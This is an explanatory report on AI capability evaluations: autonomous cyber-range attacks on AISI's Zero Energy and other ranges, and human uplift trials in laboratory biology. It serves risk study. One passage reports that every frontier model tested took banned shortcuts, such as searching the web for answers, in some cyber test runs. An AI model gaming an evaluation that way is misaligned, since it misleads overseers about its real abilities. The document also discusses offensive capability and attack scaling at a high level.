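The improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The result on Cooling Tower is some evidence of real progress, since no model had completed that range before. AISI cautioned that the first version's failure there was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because that version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections.

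Six successes in ten attempts at an attack that would take a person 20 hours show more capability than AISI could measure with its narrow tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. But this is a single task, and nobody has reported how often experts would complete it, so a 60% success rate might be worse than a good professional's or much better.

Cheating also complicates the comparison. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in AISI's cyber tests of five models, each model used a banned shortcut, such as searching the web for the answer, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. A model that takes a shortcut may get credit for hours of work that it skipped but that a timed expert following the rules had to do.

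Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have no defensive software and nobody watching for intruders, and a model is not penalized for triggering an alert. In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. RAND had argued, from its own experiments, that such tests need active defenders.

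### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, helped review its design. The range represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separately administered corporate, management and research networks. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts without login details for the company's systems and must gain administrative control of the research network.

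Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to find a way in that the designers did not intend. This also makes a human baseline much harder to produce. There is no list of steps whose times could be added up, so the only reliable way to learn how long people need would be to have them attack the network. That might take weeks, and some might never get in.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth early. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost from AISI's technical report.

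| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These are the models' hours, and no expert time has been published for the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a detailed account of the test, includes none. It reports that AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot precisely quantify the difference. AISI probably does not have human times for both ranges, since it could have used them to quantify the difference.

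In place of the missing human timings, some coverage misleadingly reported that a model did in five hours what had taken people five months. Thesis9 points out that people took five months to build the network, whereas the model took five hours to break into it. The five-hour figure is also from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. Its typical run took almost three times as long.

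Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, so the model is clearly reliable on this network. How well it would do on other networks is less certain, for several reasons:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results describe what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer would get from it.
- Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, though automated protection was running. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would escape detection or keep its access.
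- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting computer without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. They still had no login details, but they had a better position than AISI intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, and some Windows protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation.

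The missing cloud services could make the network harder to attack than a real one, because there are fewer ways in, or easier, because there is less to search. AISI also switched off internet access, but allowed it in another exercise, with seven models and 122 runs, because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI regards the results as a minimum, and Zorz reports AISI's view that better software around the model, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could all improve them.

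Because of the mistake in the starting position, any experts timed later would need the same advantage for their times to be comparable. For the next version, AISI plans separate tests starting outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

### Thresholds without people

OpenAI's threshold for the most serious level of cyber capability, "Critical", does not refer to human performance. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI considers that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate its models at this level.

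This avoids having to find and time experts, but it leaves testers to decide what counts as hardened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 100% success rate on Irregular's network-attack exercises but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI found that the same model broke into its hardened network every time. The findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were better protected, or if Zero Energy's configuration mistake mattered. The NCSC warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC nonetheless thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks.

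Thresholds of this kind will probably become more common as tests grow longer. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a complete hacking operation can take an expert weeks or months. Timing four experts on an operation lasting one working month would take about 640 hours. Irregular designed the SOLVE+ scoring system to rate the difficulty of whole operations instead.

### Months behind the leading models

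Testers can also compare a model with other models. In July 2026 AISI estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. For each open model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. In AISI's internal tests of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

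The range gives weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because AISI has few ranges and a model can stall for different reasons. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

Defenders can use the gap between closed and open models to estimate how long they have to prepare before an ability seen in a closed model becomes available to anyone, without safeguards. The NCSC has used it this way, and expects abilities like those shown on Zero Energy to reach open models during 2027.

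But a gap in months doesn't measure how capable either model is, and its meaning changes with the speed of progress. If time horizons double every eight months, a model four months behind has a time horizon about 71% as long as the leader's. If they double every 4.7 months, the figure is 55%. The gap can also be measured only in retrospect. Mythos Preview came out two months before GLM-5.2 and was far stronger on the ranges, so the time an open model would take to match it was still unknown. AISI warned that its July estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

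### Cost, speed and number of copies

Success rates can't distinguish between two models that solve a test every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about 60% lower and its median time about 64% shorter. AISI could report this progress only because it had also recorded cost and time.

Models with the same pass rate can also differ greatly in cost. Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved a set of narrow tasks every time, but Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, at their developers' advertised prices. An attacker with access to both has a strong reason to choose DeepSeek for such tasks. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the model got less far than closed models that cost much more.

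To compare costs fairly, testers need to divide the price of an attempt by the success rate. If an attempt costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $283 on average. A cheaper attack may only mean that a company has cut its prices, not that its model has improved.

The price of tokens can leave out most of the human work. When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, one model found a multi-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data, for under £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. But AISI's most experienced engineers then had to pick out the important reports, and reading through source code, an approach that had seemed easy to set up, needed the most human time. Attackers may have less of this work because they need only one weakness that works, while defenders want to find them all.

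An expert's working hours don't show how much sooner a model could finish by working through the night. A person working eight-hour days would take two and a half days to do 20 hours of work. Models don't always finish quickly, though. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted nearly two days.

The number of copies may matter more than either. A comparison with one expert treats a model as one worker, but an attacker can run many copies at once. If each attempt on a network has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. On a real network, some failures would alert the defenders, so the chance would be lower. An attacker can also spread the copies over different targets. At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, one attempt on each of 100 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17,000. Hiring 100 experts for the same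 work would cost far more, and the attacker might not find that many.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed it largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. It found that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed, and a test of whether a model can match an expert would measure none of these.

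## Whether expert-level answers help people do the work

In a simulated network, the model carries out the attack itself, and testers can see whether it works. In biology and chemistry, a person usually still has to do the laboratory work, so a model can answer questions better than an expert without helping its user get a result.

### From a test score to a laboratory result

An expert baseline measures only the quality of a model's advice. For that advice to help someone cause harm through an experiment, the user also has to ask the right question, understand the reply, follow it and notice when it is wrong, and the experiment has to work.

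Suppose a model gives a sound plan 60% of the time, a novice follows a sound plan correctly 40% of the time, and a correct attempt works 30% of the time. The novice then succeeds in about 7% of attempts. A model that gives a sound plan 90% of the time raises this to about 11%, and one that always does raises it to 12%. To raise it further, the model would have to make the plan easier to follow or help when the experiment goes wrong.

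Risk depends on how much further a person gets with the model than without it, so an expert is also the wrong reference for measuring it. If experts score 40% on a test and novices with the internet score 5%, a model that raises novices to 20% has quadrupled their score, though they are still far below the experts. A model that scores 60% on its own adds nothing if its users could find the same answers with a search engine.

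Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend giving the same tasks to people with ordinary tools such as search engines, to the model alone, and to people with the model. They define uplift as a ratio:

U = people's performance with the model / people's performance without it

A U of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, and the researchers treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. The model's scores when it works alone show whether people contributed anything or just passed on what it wrote.

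An expert baseline is still useful as an early warning. A co-author of the largest laboratory trial so far explains in a post for METR (2026) that AI companies could until recently cite models' below-expert scores on biology tests as a reason to think the risk was low. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer make that argument.

Question tests are also quick enough to run on every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting an equation to predict uplift from test scores, so that researchers would need human trials only for spot checks and worrying cases. This resembles AISI's 2024 plan to use uplift studies to set the threshold for cheaper tests. Both ideas need comparable uplift results for models of different ability, but the few public results come from different tasks.

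### AISI's study of non-experts writing protocols

In AISI's uplift study, non-experts writing protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of success if they had access to a model rather than only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The interval is well above 1, which is good evidence that the models helped people write the protocols.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Someone with a 10% chance has odds of 0.11, or one to nine. An odds ratio compares the odds of two groups:

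odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of people who succeed with a model and p₀ is the share who succeed without one. The same odds ratio can correspond to very different gains, depending on p₀.

| Succeed without a model | Succeed with a model, at an odds ratio of 4.7 | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 |
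| 70% | 92% | 1.3 |

AISI has not published the share of people who succeeded in either group, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest. The news site Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* that models make it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert can write a feasible protocol. That would be about right if hardly anyone succeeded without a model, but impossible if 40% did, because the success rate with a model would then be almost 200%.

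Transformer added that AISI had tested the ability in a real laboratory. AISI did have a selection of AI-generated protocols checked in a laboratory, but the 4.7 figure describes the protocols that non-experts wrote, and AISI doesn't report that they carried these out.

The result may also reflect the models' ability more than the participants'. By late 2024 the best models could write protocols that AISI's autograder rated feasible, so a participant could have handed in a model's text almost unchanged. AISI does not report how the models scored alone on this task or how many people took part.

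AISI also wrote that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. A wet lab is one where people handle biological or chemical samples. AISI gave no numbers and did not say how a group without a model did. The link between use and success is also hard to interpret, because persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more experiments.

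In December 2025 AISI said it aimed to release more of these results, but it listed no biology uplift study among its posts up to late October 2026. Its public evidence that models help novices in the laboratory therefore consists of two sentences.

### Novices with models against experts on written tests

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices directly with experts on computer-based tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, each typically did one longer coding task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

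Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the underlying scores as about 5% without models and 17% with them. The ratio of those scores is 3.4, so the 4.16 figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions. The models helped a lot by either figure, but novices who had them still got most answers wrong.

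Four of the eight tests had an expert baseline, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. The conditions favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not colleagues or AI. With several hours per question, the experts might have outscored the novices on some of those tests.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices therefore failed to use some of the models' good advice, even on a written test, where following it can require little more than copying. Lack of practice may not fully explain this, since some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. Users who cannot judge an answer may reject a correct one, or choose the wrong one when two models disagree.

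### Small studies with uncertain gains

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make common bacteria produce a particular protein, a three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

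With groups this small, chance could easily explain the difference. If four of the ten would have succeeded in either group, a random split would put at least three of them in the model group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the result does not show what novices could do by themselves.

The pilot is more useful for showing how advice fails in a laboratory. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. o1, which gave written answers, seemed to solve this problem, but its replies were so long that reading them slowed people down. A test of written troubleshooting can miss both faults because it doesn't require the model to identify the machine on the bench or the user to read the answer during an experiment.

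Small gains are hard to confirm in hacking as well. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reported that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that few or no people in the control group can finish, because a model cannot provide uplift on a task that everyone completes without it. But researchers learn very little if hardly anyone finishes with the model either, as happened in a much larger trial.

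### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, which ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to a control group that had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

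Participants first had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

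The tasks together stood in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial was a relatively safe one that cannot reproduce by itself. Three were core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three. The trial team gives the success rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

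| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, four people succeeded with models and five without. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the low rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

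The trial was much more likely to detect a large effect than a small one. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers. The trial would almost certainly have detected an uplift of that size, which would have meant about 25 successes with models instead of four.

If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 for protocols means that about 25% succeed with one. Most models in the trial were as new as those in the Trends Report, but only 5% of the people using them finished. Evidently, a large gain in writing plans did not lead to a large gain in completing experiments.

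Models helped with some of the work. The clearest result was in cell growing, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 stages, the model group was ahead at 21 of them.

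The researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The estimate is still plausible because it is consistent with AI users' small advantages on most tasks and stages.

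### What the forecasters expected

The results surprised people who knew the subject well. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects) to predict the trial's main result before it was known.

| Group | Prediction without models | Prediction with models |
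|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. This matters for expert baselines because experts write the questions and may not think to ask about problems that stop a novice.

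After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would about double the risk, because someone who can do the laboratory work still faces other obstacles.

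### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how cells should look or how to hold a tool. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group's opinion of the models fell, while participants without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

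More than half of the control group in Hong and colleagues' trial learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), biologists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection, because basic laboratory skills can be enough for misuse. The trial's cell-growing result supports them, but few participants managed the later tasks.

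SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable method of joining them. This step can be done on a computer and requires no manual skill.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct. Many of those people had asked for a mix of right and wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

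The success rate at the hands-on stage was thus up to 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. People who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, so the others might have done worse than 41% with the same plan. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, roughly 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32%. Better advice at this one stage might therefore have turned a slight disadvantage into a success rate 1.8 times the control group's 18%.

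So the models often failed to give good advice, even though they had beaten experts on written biology tests. AISI had seen a related weakness when models struggled to complete whole DNA designs, a task not included in its headline comparisons with experts.

The wording of the questions also mattered. Experts write most test questions, using technical language and including the relevant facts, whereas a novice may leave out the detail that decides the answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 performed much worse on poor prompts than models from 2026. Some apparent failures by users to follow advice are therefore due to a weakness in the model that doesn't show up with well-written test questions.

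### Whether the trial understates the help

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test and laboratory results. The tests may overstate what a novice can get from a model, and the trial may understate what a more skilled user could get. The reanalysis strongly supports the first explanation for mid-2025, but support for the second is more mixed.

The model group may have underused the models. Its members had only four hours of training, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial neither rules out a real benefit from heavier use nor confirms the link that AISI saw in its internal studies.

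The trial probably made success harder in some ways than it would be for a determined person outside it, because participants could study only during the sessions, had eight weeks, and could not get outside advice. The organisers also made it easier by supplying a working laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and removing filters that an ordinary user would meet. METR acknowledges that it is unclear whether the trial understates or overstates the help available outside it.

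The trial is the best public evidence on what models did for untrained people in 2025, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models able to beat PhD holders on a test made novices several times more capable in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about the end of 2026, because newer models have partly overcome the main fault that the reanalysis identified. The difficulty of hands-on work will not disappear as quickly, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

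### Newer models and trials

Newer models have also beaten experts at designing experiments, a skill closer to laboratory work than answering questions. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, working as agents with software tools, three tasks: designing pieces of DNA for assembly, writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and a more sensitive design task. For the human baseline, between nine and 13 biologists who could program and had a PhD or equivalent industry experience did each task. They had up to five hours per task and were paid $200 for each one they completed.

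The experts' average scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Every model that answered beat the median expert on each task, though some models refused the sensitive task entirely. The experts spent 175 hours in total, averaging close to the five-hour limit, which suggests that they tried but might have scored higher with more time. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the experts' errors to programming, so the low baseline partly reflects how few people are good at both biology and code.

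The researchers tested the robot task in a real laboratory with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. A human assistant photographed the robot, passed error messages to the model and ran its corrected instructions. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The user needed little manual skill because the robot did the manual work. Advice may be easier to turn into results when machines can do the work, and a trial in which novices do everything by hand would not measure this.

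Models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a real project. Gamow Labs, a company working on AI for biology, built 20 tasks from records of real experiments. In each task, a model sees what the scientists knew and has to choose the next step. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria in September 2026 (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, *LabBench*, 2026).

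The models usually interpreted the earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed, though a novice couldn't supply that hint. But the criteria follow what the original scientists decided, so a different sensible choice loses marks, and Reilly and colleagues give no score for human experts on the same tasks. The 41% therefore shows that the models have room to improve, but not whether they do worse than people.

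Companies have also begun to test AI on routine laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduced 100 tasks built on raw experimental data. OpenAI thought that older tests, which used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, might miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

None of these tests involves a novice, and no public laboratory trial seems to have had novices use models from 2026. Such trials are slow to set up. The trial with 153 novices took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

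The control group is also becoming harder to define. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, to limit their control group to the internet alone, and four of its 76 members still reported occasional AI use. In a recent pilot on software research, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the comparison group had an older model rather than no AI. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

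Comparing a new model with an older one shows what the new release adds. This would suit a company deciding whether to release a model when similar ones are already public, but it leaves out what the older models already contributed. Small gains, each measured against the previous model, could add up to a large one that no single study shows.

Trials with trained scientists are even rarer. In its post, METR calls for pilot studies of how much models help experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to define. A model that beats the average specialist on a test may matter more to experts than to novices, because experts can recognise a good answer and have the skill to use it.

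Forecasters in the second survey expected a repeat of the novice trial with 2026 models to find a success rate of about 7% in the model group, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND showed how many participants had worked from a wrong plan.
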